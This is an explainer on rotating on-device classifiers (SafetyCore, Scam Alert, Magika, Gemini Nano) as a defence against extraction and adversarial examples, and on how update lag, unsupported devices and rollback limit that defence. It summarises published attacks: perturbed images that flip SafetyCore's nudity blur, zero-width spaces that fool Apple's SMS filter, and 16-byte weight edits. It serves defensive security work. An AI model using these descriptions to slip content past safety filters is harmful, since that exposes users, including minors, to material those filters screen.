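# Update lag, fragmented device fleets and rollback as limits on rotating on-device models

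## Why vendors replace the models they ship on devices

An on-device model is a machine-learning model that runs on the user's phone or computer instead of a server. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training, are stored on the device. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, for jobs such as filtering text messages, ranking contacts and analysing photographs. Vendors choose this design because it is fast, works without a connection and keeps private data on the phone. WhatsApp, for example, encrypts messages end to end, so its parent company, Meta, cannot search them for fraud on a server. In August 2026, Meta described Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature then in limited beta, which downloads a small classifier to the phone and warns the user when a message from a non-contact resembles a known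 scam (Meta, 2026).

The price of the design is that anyone who owns a phone also holds a copy of the model.

### Extraction and adversarial examples

Extraction means recovering a working copy of an on-device model from the device or its app. It is hard to prevent because an attacker can buy the same phone, and the phone must at some point hold the weights in a form its processor can use. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the app has to decrypt it before running the model, and someone with full control of the phone can copy it then. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that a 2021 study of Android apps by Sun and colleagues found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, and that extraction still worked on 66% of those that did. Those figures are old, but Apple's built-in models do not look much better protected. Agyemang and colleagues found learned parameters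 in plaintext in 368 of the 1,137 model artifacts they collected. Meta, by contrast, publishes Scam Alert's weights so that outsiders can check what the model looks for.

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for mobile on-device AI, points out that custom encryption and unusual software frameworks can make a model laborious to find, decrypt and rebuild. These measures can delay extraction, but a vendor would be unwise to rely on them for lasting secrecy.

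What an attacker does with the copy depends on the model. For a classifier that screens content, the obvious use is to build adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines these as samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with only a minimal perturbation. The method is training turned around. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to make a loss L(θ; x, y) small, where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is for an input x with correct label y. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a small change δ to the input:

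maximise L(θ; x + δ, y), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

The gradient of L with respect to x gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Computing it directly requires the weights, which is why extraction matters. An attacker without the weights has to query the model on a server and learn from its answers, and the vendor can count those queries and block them. With an extracted copy, the attacker can make any number of attempts on their own hardware, where the vendor can't observe them.

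Researchers have known of such attacks on spam filters since 2004 and on deep neural networks since 2013, and every remedy NIST lists still has a serious drawback. The best-known remedy, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tried it on Magika, a Google model that identifies file types. Gmail uses Magika to route attachments to the right malware scanner. Training the model to resist changes of up to 15 bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%. Few vendors could accept that loss in a product that handles millions of files.

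### The SafetyCore case

Android System SafetyCore is a Google system service, introduced in November 2024 and distributed through the Play Store. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it runs on Android 9 and later and gives apps a common way to classify unwanted content without sending it to Google. Google Messages uses it for Sensitive Content Warnings, which blur images and videos that seem to contain nudity and warn users before they view or send them. The feature is on by default for teenagers and off by default for adults. Google acknowledges on its help page that the feature may miss nudity or detect it where there is none.

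Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), of the French company Skyld AI, deliberately caused such errors in *Breaking SafetyCore*. On a Google Pixel 6 with Android 15 and SafetyCore version 1.0.757930370, they found the model unencrypted among the files the service had downloaded. The model takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and returns four scores. Explicit pictures raised some of the scores above 0.5, while benign ones left them below. The researchers used their extracted copy to slightly alter three harmless images, then sent the images to an Android device through Google Messages. All three appeared blurred, with a warning about possible explicit content.

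The opposite result, in which an explicit image arrives unblurred, is more worrying. Guyomard and colleagues write that the same method achieves it and that an attacker can pick either result, but they do not illustrate it for ethical reasons. The published demonstration therefore consists of three images, all showing the less harmful result, with no success rate over a larger set. It does show that an attack computed on an extracted copy of the model works in the real app.

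They make two remarks that bear on replacing models. The first is that "the same AI model is shared across all Android devices", which means one extracted copy endangers every phone that runs the model. The second, made while comparing kinds of attack, is that adversarial examples "may not transfer to new model versions", so a new model might undo the damage. Neither remark is a measurement, because they tested only one version of the service.

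More apps may also come to rely on that one model. In September 2026, Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* reported that an Android 17 beta contained code to connect SafetyCore to the system's photo picker, which many apps use. Google had not launched the function, and such code does not always reach a release.

### From hiding the model to replacing it

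Most research on protecting on-device models tries to keep the copy out of the attacker's hands or to make it useless there. Huang and colleagues sort the published defences into four categories:

- Obfuscation disguises the model's structure and weights. One system in the survey, DynaMO, cut weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52%.
- Authorization ties the model to its app, so that a stolen copy gives poor answers without the app's key.
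- Trusted execution environments (TEEs) run all or part of the model in an area of the processor isolated from the main operating system.
- Watermarking plants a recognisable behaviour in the model, by which the owner can later prove that a suspect copy is stolen.

The survey has no category for replacing a model regularly or for stopping a device from going back to an old one. The word "rollback" occurs once, in a remark about undoing the operations of AI agents. A second review, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), covers 71 works and finds a related imbalance. Adversarial attacks make up roughly a third of the attack literature, yet no defence paper addresses them, while half of the defences concern theft of intellectual property. Huang and colleagues, however, also credit obfuscation with hindering adversarial attacks, reasonably arguing that a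 model is harder to attack when it is harder to copy. That benefit lasts only until someone has a working copy. After that, a watermark may help the vendor prove ownership, but it does not protect users from adversarial attacks.

Rotation means replacing a deployed model with a differently trained one on a regular schedule, so that attacks built on the old model lose effect. It assumes that attackers already have a copy of the model. Whether their attacks lose effect depends on transfer, which is how well an attack built on one model works against another. Because training involves chance in the starting weights and the order of the data, two models trained for the same task can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still draw the boundary between classes in slightly different places. An adversarial example built with a minimal change lies only just across the boundary of the model it was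 made for, so a retrained model may classify it correctly.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much retraining protects Magika from attacks that make small changes to a file. Changing 10 bytes fooled the model used to build the attack about 90% of the time, and a model retrained with a different random seed 35% of the time. That is a large drop for the little effort retraining takes, but 35% is still not safe. Attackers could also regain much of their success by training several substitute models and searching for changes that fooled all of them at once.

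Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) are even more pessimistic about plain retraining. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, they argue that models trained on the same data tend to end up alike, so attacks on one carry over to the next. Their method makes versions differ more by mixing different synthetic data into each one's training set. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, an attack built on one version then succeeded against another 19% of the time on average. An attack built on all seven earlier versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time, although a filter for suspicious inputs reduced that to 22.5%. An attacker who keeps every retired model therefore has more models to build attacks from after each rotation, and the training of each new version has to differ by more than its random seed.

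Ding and colleagues also assume that the owner detects each leak and responds with a new version. A vendor of on-device models usually doesn't learn of a leak, because an attacker can extract the model entirely on a phone they bought. This is the argument for replacing models on a fixed schedule. Some of the infrastructure for doing so already exists for other reasons. Meta, for example, delivers Scam Alert's model separately from the app so that it can respond to new scam tactics without forcing users to upgrade. Other models hardly change. Agyemang and colleagues found six SMS-filter models on an iPhone X running iOS 16.7, and four of them were byte-for-byte identical to files on their iOS 26.1 device. An attack on one of those four files doesn't need to transfer to a different model to work on the newer system.

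A new model protects a phone only once the phone runs it. Gmail runs Magika on Google's servers, so when Google put a defended version into production after the study, users had nothing to install. SafetyCore's model runs on each phone, so each phone has to receive the new version. Rotation assumes that a vendor's fleet, meaning all the devices that run some version of its model, actually installs the update. The old attack remains fully effective on any phone that has not.

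### Sender, owner and intruder

How much that matters depends on who is attacking. Huang and colleagues classify adversaries by whether they touch the input, the model file or the running computation. For rotation, it is more useful to ask whose device the attack happens on and who controls which model version that device runs.

A sender directs crafted inputs at other people's devices. For example, a scammer might reword a message until Scam Alert no longer flags it, and because the weights are public, the scammer can do this on their own computer. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible zero-width spaces into 20 test messages, which changed the verdict of Apple's Indian-English SMS filter on 13 of them. Even before any manipulation, Apple's SMS classifiers labelled eight or nine of ten hand-written phishing messages as "Transactional", and rotation does not help against an error the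 next model shares. Huang and colleagues consider control over inputs a strong and less practical assumption, because users normally supply their own. That may hold for an app that examines a photograph of the user's skin, but it does not hold for Scam Alert or Sensitive Content Warnings, which screen what strangers send. Senders cannot choose the model on the recipient's phone, so rotation can help against them, provided the recipient has the update.

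The owner controls the device that runs the model and wants the model to give a different answer. For example, a teenager with a supervised Google account cannot switch off Sensitive Content Warnings. Only a parent can, through Google's Family Link app. If the teenager has an image that gets past the current model, a new model might detect it, so the simplest response is not to install the new one. An adult can turn the feature off in the settings instead.

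An intruder who breaks into someone else's device may be able to tamper with its models. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in one weight file of the system's interaction-prediction model, which flipped its output on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They saw no check that caught the change while the system was running. On an ordinary iPhone, the models under the system folder are on a sealed, read-only volume, so the intruder would first have to defeat that protection. An intruder who did so could tamper with a new model as easily as an old one, or restore an earlier version with a known weakness, which rollback protection in software updating is meant to prevent.

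## How a new model reaches a device

Update lag is the time between the release of a new model and when a given device starts using it. In that time the device checks for the model, downloads it, installs it and loads it into memory. The device keeps using the old model until the new one is loaded. The length of the lag depends largely on whether the model is delivered inside an app, through a background service, with a browser or as part of the operating system.

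### From release to use

Vendors seldom offer a new version to every device at once. In a staged rollout, a small share of devices gets it first, and the vendor raises the share if no faults appear. This is a sensible precaution for a classifier, since a bad one could start blurring ordinary family photographs on millions of phones, but some devices get the offer days or weeks after others. 9to5Google (2026) warns in its list of Google's September system updates that some capabilities take months to launch fully. A model inside an Android system release is delayed further, because the phone's maker must adapt and test the release for each of its phones, and mobile carriers sometimes run their own tests.

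The device then has to check for the new version. Chrome looks for updates to Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for phones and computers, when the browser starts, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025). On Android phones, Gemini Nano runs in a service called AICore, which needs a current configuration from Google's servers before it can offer a model to an app. On a phone that has just been set up or reset, this usually takes a few minutes to a few hours, and a restart can speed it up, according to Google's *Get started with Prompt API*. These waits are short for a phone in daily use, but a tablet that is switched off for a month can't check for updates during that time.

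Large downloads may also have to wait for Wi-Fi. A model download from Google Play that exceeds 200 MB does not start over mobile data until the user agrees, according to Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*. If the app doesn't display the request for consent, the download waits for Wi-Fi. Play can shrink an update by sending only the differences between the old files and the new ones, but this probably helps little with a retrained model, in which most of the weights have changed. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano in full at every update for that reason. This creates a small conflict for rotation, because a new model that differs more from the old one should withstand old attacks better but needs a larger patch. A classifier of a few megabytes largely avoids the problem, because it is small enough to send whole.

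Storage and power can add to the delay. Chrome requires 22 GB of free disk space to first install Gemini Nano (Google, 2024), but it skips this check when it updates the model. Operating systems often postpone background work until a device is charging and idle, but Google lists no such condition for models that Play delivers.

Installing a new model may depend on other software. In August 2026 Microsoft updated Phi Silica, a small language model shipped with some Windows computers. Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026) lists the latest cumulative Windows update as a prerequisite, so a computer without that update does not get the new model. Other updates need a restart. BGR's *How To Access Your Android Phone's Secret System Update Menu* reports that most of Android's system services update with one tap, but that a module called "Mainline services" required a restart.

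A newly installed model has no effect until a program loads it, and a program that has already read the old weights into memory can keep using them until it restarts or reads the new file. Chrome avoids this by hot swapping, in which it uses the old model during the download and then switches to the new one without a restart. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, AICore keeps both versions on the phone for up to three days so that the phone can revert at once if the new one causes errors. But this also keeps an old model with a known weakness available during that time.

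### Models inside apps

The simplest channel is the app package. The model is a file in the app, so a new model requires a new release of the app. The developer decides when to release it, the app store distributes it, and the user can refuse it by switching off automatic updates. The developer also sets a minimum system version. Once an app stops supporting Android 10, phones running Android 10 cannot get a new classifier from its later releases.

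Google Play lets developers move a model into an AI pack, a separate part of the release that can hold up to 1.5 GB. Play delivers the pack together with the app, in the background just after installation, or when the app requests it. With the last option, the app doesn't request the pack unless someone opens the app.

Play updates AI packs together with the app, so a model in a separate pack still has no update schedule of its own. In *Android On-device AI Model Delivery and Version Management*, an engineer calls this the core problem with a similar kind of pack and describes a separate channel that delivers models independently and can quickly return devices to an earlier version. Meta also delivers its Scam Alert model separately from its app. Developers who do this have to build the version management that the store would otherwise provide.

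AI packs also let a developer send different models to different phones, selected by memory, chip or phone model. In Google's example, phones that match none of the developer's groups receive an empty pack. Suppose a developer trains a larger classifier and limits it to phones with at least 6 GB of memory. After the update, phones with less memory could have no classifier, which would make the old attack irrelevant but leave their users without a filter. The developer can prevent this by including a smaller default model.

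### Models in Android system services

SafetyCore is one of the background programs that Google calls system services. Google updates them automatically by default on all Google-certified Android devices, so neither an app's developer nor the phone's maker has to release anything. Play services, the best known of them, has long let Google add features to phones without an Android update, as Android Authority explains. Google's release notes for the first half of 2026 list a new version of Play services almost every week. But each service has its own releases, so this pace doesn't show how often SafetyCore's model changes.

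Google distributed AICore as an ordinary Play Store app until June 2026, when it moved to system services, according to Jetstream's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services*. AICore has no direct internet access and downloads its models through a companion app, Private Compute Services, as Google's *Gemini Nano* describes. Bayton's *Private Compute Services* reports that the companion app also gets its updates through Google Play rather than with Android releases.

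Users can refuse these updates. A page in the phone's settings, available on Android 6 and later according to Android Authority, lists the services and lets the user remove or disable them. Malwarebytes' *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* points readers to instructions for uninstalling or disabling SafetyCore, although Google recommends keeping it. The settings page also has a "Remove updates" button, according to Google's *Manage system services settings*. On Android, removing a preinstalled app's updates generally restores the version that came with the phone, so a user may be able to go back to an older service.

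The two services reach different sets of phones. SafetyCore needs only Android 9, released in 2018, while AICore needs Android 14 and its features vary by device and manufacturer. For apps that write their own prompts, Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists the Pixel 9 with a version called nano-v2 and the Pixel 10 with nano-v3. A newer phone does not always have the newer model. OPPO's Find X8 has nano-v3, but its Find N5, which came out a few months later, has nano-v2. In April, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google planned to launch the next version, Gemini Nano 4, on new flagship phones.

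An attack on nano-v2 still works on phones that use that model after nano-v3 appears on other phones. To rotate the model on the nano-v2 phones, Google would have to retrain nano-v2 and send them the result.

### Models in browsers and Windows

Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, includes a component updater that replaces parts of the browser without a new browser release. The updater normally starts checking for updates six minutes after start-up and pauses between installations, according to Chromium's *Component Updater*. Microsoft's Edge, which uses the same code, checked one minute after start-up and then every five hours, according to text/plain's *Updating Browsers Quickly* (2019). On this schedule, a small file could reach a browser in daily use within hours of its release.

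Gemini Nano, which powers scam detection and other features in Chrome, has heavier requirements. In Chrome it runs on desktops and laptops but not on phones, and it needs either more than 4 GB of video memory, or 16 GB of RAM and four processor cores. The download requires an unmetered connection. Google controls when the model updates. Ellis (2025) asked in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control* whether everyone has to use the latest version, and Thomas Steiner of Google replied that there was no way to keep using an older one.

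Google has begun to offer a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads, although Android Authority found that not all users had the switch yet. Chrome also deletes the model automatically when disk space runs low, and downloads it again only when a website or extension requests it.

Windows Update installs Phi Silica automatically, but only on Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers with a processor for AI tasks. Users can pause Windows Update, but they cannot uninstall Phi Silica. Of the nine AI components that Microsoft delivers to these computers, users can remove only Image Creation, according to Notebookcheck.

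Microsoft's release history shows that one model can reach devices at different times even within this single channel. On 26 March 2026, computers with Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2 received Phi Silica 1.2603. Computers with the newer version 26H1 received it about a month later, on 30 April, the same day the older systems moved on to 1.2604. Timing also varied by chip. On 29 January, Microsoft updated Phi Silica on AMD and Qualcomm computers with 24H2 or 25H2 but not on Intel ones, which got their next update on 24 February. A new version number does not prove that the weights changed, but a vendor that rotated its model through this channel would face the same gaps.

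### Models in operating system releases

Apple updates the language model behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, with the operating system. In February 2026 Apple told developers that the model changes when a person updates to iOS 26.4. Apple sets the release date, but the owner decides when to install the update. Anyone who stays on iOS 26.3, whether from lack of storage, dislike of the new design or neglect, keeps the old model.

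Apple may be able to send a model without a new system version. A reader commenting on NatashaTheRobot, a developer's blog, describes one such update, which arrived through the Apple Intelligence settings during the first iOS 26 beta. This is weak evidence, and the same reader recalls Apple engineers saying that developers could expect new models with new system versions.

A device that runs the newest system may not get the newest model. iOS 27 runs on every iPhone that runs iOS 26, including phones as old as the iPhone 11, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* (2026). But Apple Intelligence requires at least an iPhone 15 Pro, and some features depend on a more powerful on-device model that only the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro or later can run, as TechPP (2026) reports.

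Changing a model also creates work for developers whose software builds on it. Until recently, developers could train adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise Apple's model for one app. Each version of the training toolkit contained model files for a particular range of system versions, and Apple told developers to train an adapter for each toolkit version if they wanted to support people on different systems. Apple no longer supports adapters as of its version 27 systems, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum. In Chrome, every new version of Gemini Nano likewise requires a new set of such weights. Frequent rotation would multiply this work. A stand-alone classifier is easier to replace if the new one takes the same input and returns the same kind of scores.

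### System version and model version

Every device has a system version and a model version, and the delivery channel determines how closely the two are linked. On an iPhone that runs Apple Intelligence, model updates arrive with system updates, so developers who need different prompts for different models can check the system version. Apple's sample code treats versions 26.0 to 26.3 as having one model and 26.4 as having another.

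SafetyCore has its own version numbers. APKMirror's *What's new in Android System SafetyCore 1.0.910741710* lists a later release than the one Guyomard and colleagues attacked. It still supports Android 9 and later, and a phone can install it without any change to Android. The service's version may not identify the model, because a service that downloads its model could replace it without changing its own version number. Gemini Nano is easier to identify on Android, where an app can request the name of the model that the phone uses. Chrome deliberately hides the model's version from websites but shows it to users on an internal page.

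Estimating update lag requires figures that match the channel delivering the model. Statistics on how many phones run each Android version are useful for a model inside the system image, the system software that the phone's maker installs and updates, because the model is as old as the image. They are a poor guide to SafetyCore. A phone still on Android 9 can run a SafetyCore model released last week, and a phone with the latest Android can run an outdated one if its owner has blocked the service's updates.

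### One classifier sent three ways

Suppose a vendor retrains a 10 MB image classifier and publishes it on 1 December 2026. The example phone went on sale in late 2022, and its maker issued the last system update in October 2025, leaving it on Android 13. The owner has Wi-Fi at home and leaves automatic updates on. Updates to the app and the system service roll out in stages over a week and reach this phone last.

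| Step | App update | System service | System image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor publishes the model | 1 December | 1 December | 1 December |
| Phone gets the offer | 8 December | 8 December | Never |
| Phone downloads and installs it | Night of 8 December | Night of 8 December | Never |
| A program loads it | 11 December, when the owner opens the app | 9 December, when a messaging app asks for a classification | Never |
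| Update lag | 10 days | 8 days | No end |
| Age of the model in use on 31 December | 1 month | 1 month | At least 14 months |

The phone still runs Android 13 in all three cases. The app's extra two days do no harm if the app screens nothing while closed, but they would matter if the old version kept running in the background with the old weights in memory.

If the maker still supported the phone, the phone would eventually receive the classifier in a system image. For example, the maker might settle the contents of its next release in early December, test it over the winter and publish it on 15 March. If the owner installed it a week later, the lag would be 111 days. A vendor that rotates its model on the first of every month would have published three newer versions by then, so the classifier would already be out of date when it was installed.

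The system service loses its advantage when the phone doesn't meet a model's requirements. AICore requires Android 14, so this phone could receive a new SafetyCore model within days but could not run any version of Gemini Nano through AICore.

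## Devices that update late and devices that cannot update

After a vendor releases a new model, two kinds of device continue to run the old one. A laggard device has the new model available but has not started using it. An unsupported device cannot receive the new model because of its system version, its hardware or its vendor. On the day of release, the two kinds cannot be told apart by the model version they run. Over the following weeks, the number of laggards falls as they install the update, while the number of unsupported devices stays the same until owners replace them or the vendor makes a compatible model.

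A vendor that confuses devices that update late with devices that cannot update will spend money on the wrong remedy. A smaller download or a reminder may get a late device updated sooner, but neither helps a phone with too little memory for the new model.

### Four test cases

A working phone left in a drawer for six months is late, but it can catch up within hours of connecting to Wi-Fi. If it stays there for four years, the current model may require a system version that the phone never received, which would make the phone unsupported.

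A wildlife camera with a built-in animal classifier and no network connection gets a new model only when someone brings it on a memory card. Its maker publishes a new model every month, and the camera could run each one. If a ranger visits every six months, a new model waits up to six months, and five out of six versions never run on the camera. This camera updates late, and the delay depends on when the ranger visits. A similar camera with no way to load a new file is unsupported from the day it leaves the factory, even if its chip could run every later model.

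A phone whose maker has stopped updates, like the Android 13 phone in the earlier example, can no longer get new versions of a model inside the system image but can still get new SafetyCore models. Whether a device is supported therefore depends on the model and how it is delivered, as well as on the device.

The last case is a cheap new phone that has too little memory for the new classifier, even though it runs the latest Android version and its owner installs updates promptly. Waiting will not help, but the vendor chose the memory requirement, so a phone sometimes "cannot update" because nobody paid to develop a model that would fit.

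A phone whose owner has switched off updates counts as a late updater because the new model is available for it, but it may never update. On a graph of the old model's share over time, these phones and the unsupported devices together form the flat part at the end. A vendor can tell the two groups apart by checking which of the remaining devices meet the new model's requirements.

### Delays at phone makers and carriers

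Most measurements of update delay concern Android's security updates. Google publishes a bulletin of fixes every month, and each phone reports a security patch level, a date that shows how far it has caught up. These updates usually take the same route as a model inside the system image, so their delays are weak evidence about models delivered in other ways.

*Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) is the most complete study of the whole update route, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers 1,953 update announcements from the four largest US carriers, for 274 phone and tablet models, between August 2015 and December 2019. Makers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release an update after Google's bulletin, and that figure hardly changed over the four years. Phones built for Project Treble, a redesign of Android meant to make updating easier,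 got their updates seven days sooner on average than other phones, but still waited 19 days.

Jones and colleagues studied when owners installed the updates, using 152 million web requests to a US social network from 2019, linked to 9.1 million user identifiers. The requests identified the software each phone was running. The median phone showed the update 11 days after the carrier announced it. The researchers warn that owners may be quicker than this suggests. Users logged in only every six days on average, so a phone could have installed the update days before the owner's next login. Carriers also release updates in stages, so a phone might not have received the offer on the day of the announcement.

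*50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) shows how the delay changes as a phone ages, using a much larger dataset of about 367,000 official update records from 2014 to 2023 for 599 devices made by Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. Samsung accounts for 354,000 of the records, so the detailed results are mostly about Samsung. The records show when the maker published an update, not when anyone installed it.

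Samsung typically starts a phone on monthly updates, then moves it to a quarterly list and later to a twice-yearly one. Cheaper phones and tablets may start on a slower list. The service deteriorates at each step:

| Samsung support type | Average number of updates received | Median time between updates | Average delay after Google's bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 33 | 30 days | 25 days |
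| Quarterly | 9 | 53 days | 42 days |
| Twice a year | 4 | 91 days | 62 days |

The delay reached 300 days for some models that were still on a support list. The delay also varied by country. Among Samsung devices on monthly support, it was about 20 days in the five countries with the most updates, which include Luxembourg and India. It was around 50 days in the five countries with the fewest, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, where devices received fewer than half as many updates over roughly the same period. Carriers made little difference. On monthly support, the delay was 29 days for carrier-branded devices and 26 days for others.

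Support also ends sooner in practice than the lists suggest. The average times on each list add up to about six years, but the average Samsung device in the records received updates over a span of only 757 days. The average was 583 days for Oppo and 170 for Xiaomi. Some of these devices were still receiving updates when the study ended, so the true spans are longer.

Some devices are officially supported but go months without an update. Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 for monthly updates, yet four US carrier versions had gone almost ten months without one. An outsider couldn't tell whether those phones were late or abandoned, and in either case their owners had no update to install.

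An unsupported phone accumulates known vulnerabilities over time. Acar and colleagues matched each phone's last Android version and chip to the vulnerabilities published after its final update. The average unpatched device had 76 known vulnerabilities within three months and 382 after about two years. A classifier that cannot be updated would also be exposed to more attacks over time if attackers kept finding new ways past it, but these are harder to count because nobody publishes monthly bulletins of known attacks on classifiers.

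A phone can receive regular updates and still lack a particular fix. In the records that Acar and colleagues examined, Google's Pixel phones received every monthly patch level without delay. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured delay from an earlier point, when developers of the Linux kernel, the core on which Android is built, first published a fix. In the eight cases where a fix reached a Pixel 9 or Pixel 10 during the study, the median delay was 181 days. In nine other cases, the fix had not arrived by the end of the study.

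The 181-day figure is not a typical delay for all kernel fixes. It comes from only eight vulnerabilities, and the researchers chose ones for which their AI system had built a working exploit. For one of them, a corrected version of the relevant kernel branch was available on 1 July 2026. Over the next 76 days, the Pixel 10 received three firmware releases, two of which updated its kernel, but none contained the fix. A model inside a system image could remain outdated in the same way on a phone that appears fully up to date.

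### Delays in installing updates

A phone's patch level alone does not show whether its maker or its owner delayed an update. In January 2024 Microsoft researchers found a way to separate the two causes, using one week of data on millions of Android devices from Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' phones. For each phone model, they compared the newest patch level on any device, excluding a few outliers, with the median. The newest shows what the maker has made available, and the median shows what the typical device has installed.

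Of the 100 most common models, 81 had an update no more than three months old. For five others, the latest update was at least ten months old. Three of those five had received the four years of updates their maker promised, and that period had ended. The other two received their last updates less than three years after release, and the researchers found no update commitment from their makers.

Late installation was more common than such long gaps in the supply of updates. In 32 of the 100 models, the median device was at least two months behind the newest update, and in six it was at least ten months behind. At least three of those six models were for commercial use. The researchers suspect that companies hold back updates on devices their business depends on, and also mention unreliable internet connections and carriers that have yet to publish an update. Like the wildlife camera, a handheld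 scanner in a warehouse may go a long time without updates, even though it has a wireless connection.

Company-managed phones are not typical of all phones, because employers can force updates that private owners would ignore and block updates they would install. The best results came from office phones that Google recommends to businesses. For 47 of the 50 most common models in that group, the median device was within two months of the newest update. In the same data, iPhones and iPads adopted new versions faster than Android devices overall, but the gap was much smaller for the recommended phones.

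For a model inside an app, the speed of app updates is a better guide. Lin (2021), in *Understanding Diffusion of Recurrent Innovations*, tracked the app versions that 17.1 million Android users in China opened from August 2018 to June 2019, across 217,285 apps. Openings matter here because the model does nothing until the app loads it. Most existing users who moved to a new version did so within days, probably because many had automatic updates on.

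For about 90% of app versions, more than a fifth of users were what Lin calls preservers, who stay with a version although newer ones exist. This probably overstates the number of outdated apps in use. Lin's curves place each user on the version they last opened, so someone who stopped using an app can look like someone who refuses to update it.

Another part of the study partly avoids that problem by counting only people who had used an app in the 30 days before a new release. They opened the new version within 30 days of its release in only 222,432 of 1,063,244 cases, or about 21%. Some of the others may not have opened the app at all or may have skipped to a later version. Even so, a vendor that delivers a classifier with an app should not assume that nearly everyone has it after a month.

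Two of Lin's results are especially problematic for rotation. People were more likely to adopt a new version, and did so sooner, when an app had longer gaps between releases. This is a correlation, and automatic updating may weaken it, but it suggests that a monthly schedule could make adoption slower and less likely. People who had been slow to install the previous version were also more likely to remain on the next one, so the same users tend to be behind every time.

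A few users went back to an older version after trying a newer one. More than a fifth of users did so for only about 0.5% of versions, but a device that has received the new model may still not keep it.

The data are from 2018 and 2019 and from China, where people mostly get Android apps from stores other than Google Play. A smaller study that Lin cites followed one app on Google Play and found that half the users of an old version had not updated seven days after a new one came out. Neither result is recent enough to give a reliable figure for an app in 2026, but they suggest that many users update quickly while others take much longer, and that these late updates matter more for rotation than those in the first few days.

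### Android and iOS version shares

Google no longer publishes a regular chart of Android versions. At irregular intervals, it adds cumulative figures to Android Studio, its program for app developers, and journalists calculate each version's share from them. The table compares the shares for December 2025 from heise's *New numbers on version distribution* with those for October 2026 from IT之家's *超越所有前代！Android 16用这个数据证明了它是最成功的安卓系统* (2026).

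| Android version | 1 December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Not yet released | 1.0% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| 15 | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| 14 | 17.2% | 15.3% |
| 13 | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 13.7% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| 9 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 8 or older | 4.6% | 2.9% |

The newer figures date from 19 October, according to Kurfürst (2026) in *Android 17 běží jen na 1 % mobilů*. Android 17 had been out for about four months and had reached 1% of devices. Android 16 had reached 7.5% in the earlier count, but it had been out for almost six months. Sharma (2026) points out in *Android 17 is barely making a dent* that the two releases had not had the same time to spread.

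For a model that depends on the system version, the oldest versions in the table matter more than the newest. In October 2026, 43.6% of devices ran Android 13 or older, down from 56% in December 2025. Google ended support for Android 12 in March 2025, and Bayton's *Android versions* lists Android 13 as out of support by mid-2026.

Much of the decline probably comes from people buying new phones rather than from slow updating. Android 9 lost 31% of its share between the two counts and Android 13 lost only 15%, even though phones on Android 13 are more likely to receive a newer version. That pattern makes sense if old phones break or their owners replace them. The share of unsupported phones in a fleet can therefore fall even though each unsupported phone stays unsupported.

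The same table gives an upper limit on how many devices each of Google's services can reach. In October, 97.1% of the counted devices met SafetyCore's minimum of Android 9. Only 56.4% met AICore's minimum of Android 14, and many of those lack the required hardware. In a small database of preinstalled Android software, Bayton's *Android 17* lists AICore on 26 device profiles and a navigation bar component on 140. The database is not a representative sample, but it suggests that the Android version is far from the only obstacle.

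Apple's figures show update lag almost separately from the effect of devices that cannot update. iOS 26 came out on 15 September 2025. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* reports that after 150 days it was running on 74% of iPhones introduced in the previous four years and on 66% of all iPhones. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) reports that the shares had risen to 86% and 79% by 7 June 2026.

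Every iPhone from the previous four years can run iOS 26, so those without it could have updated but had not. Almost nine months after the release, 14% of these phones still lacked it, down from 26% less than four months earlier. This lag remained even though Apple controls both the phone and the software and no other maker has to adapt the update. AppleInsider's *iOS 26 adoption rate isn't the crisis some analysts are portraying* explains that the figures for all iPhones are worse because older phones stay in use and some of them cannot run the newest system.

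iOS 27 has since overtaken iOS 26. Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*, put it at 60.7% of iPhones in early December. That number comes from the Czech site's own tracking and is not strictly comparable with Apple's. Even with a generous allowance for error, though, new versions of iOS spread far faster than new versions of Android. A model inside an iOS release would reach most iPhones within months, while one inside an Android release could take years to reach most Android phones.

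### Devices missing from the counts

Google's Android version figures cover only devices that contacted the Play Store within a seven-day period, so they exclude phones left unused in a drawer and cameras that stay offline. Because Android is open source, companies can also build devices on it without Google's apps and services. The figures exclude these devices too, including most phones sold in mainland China.

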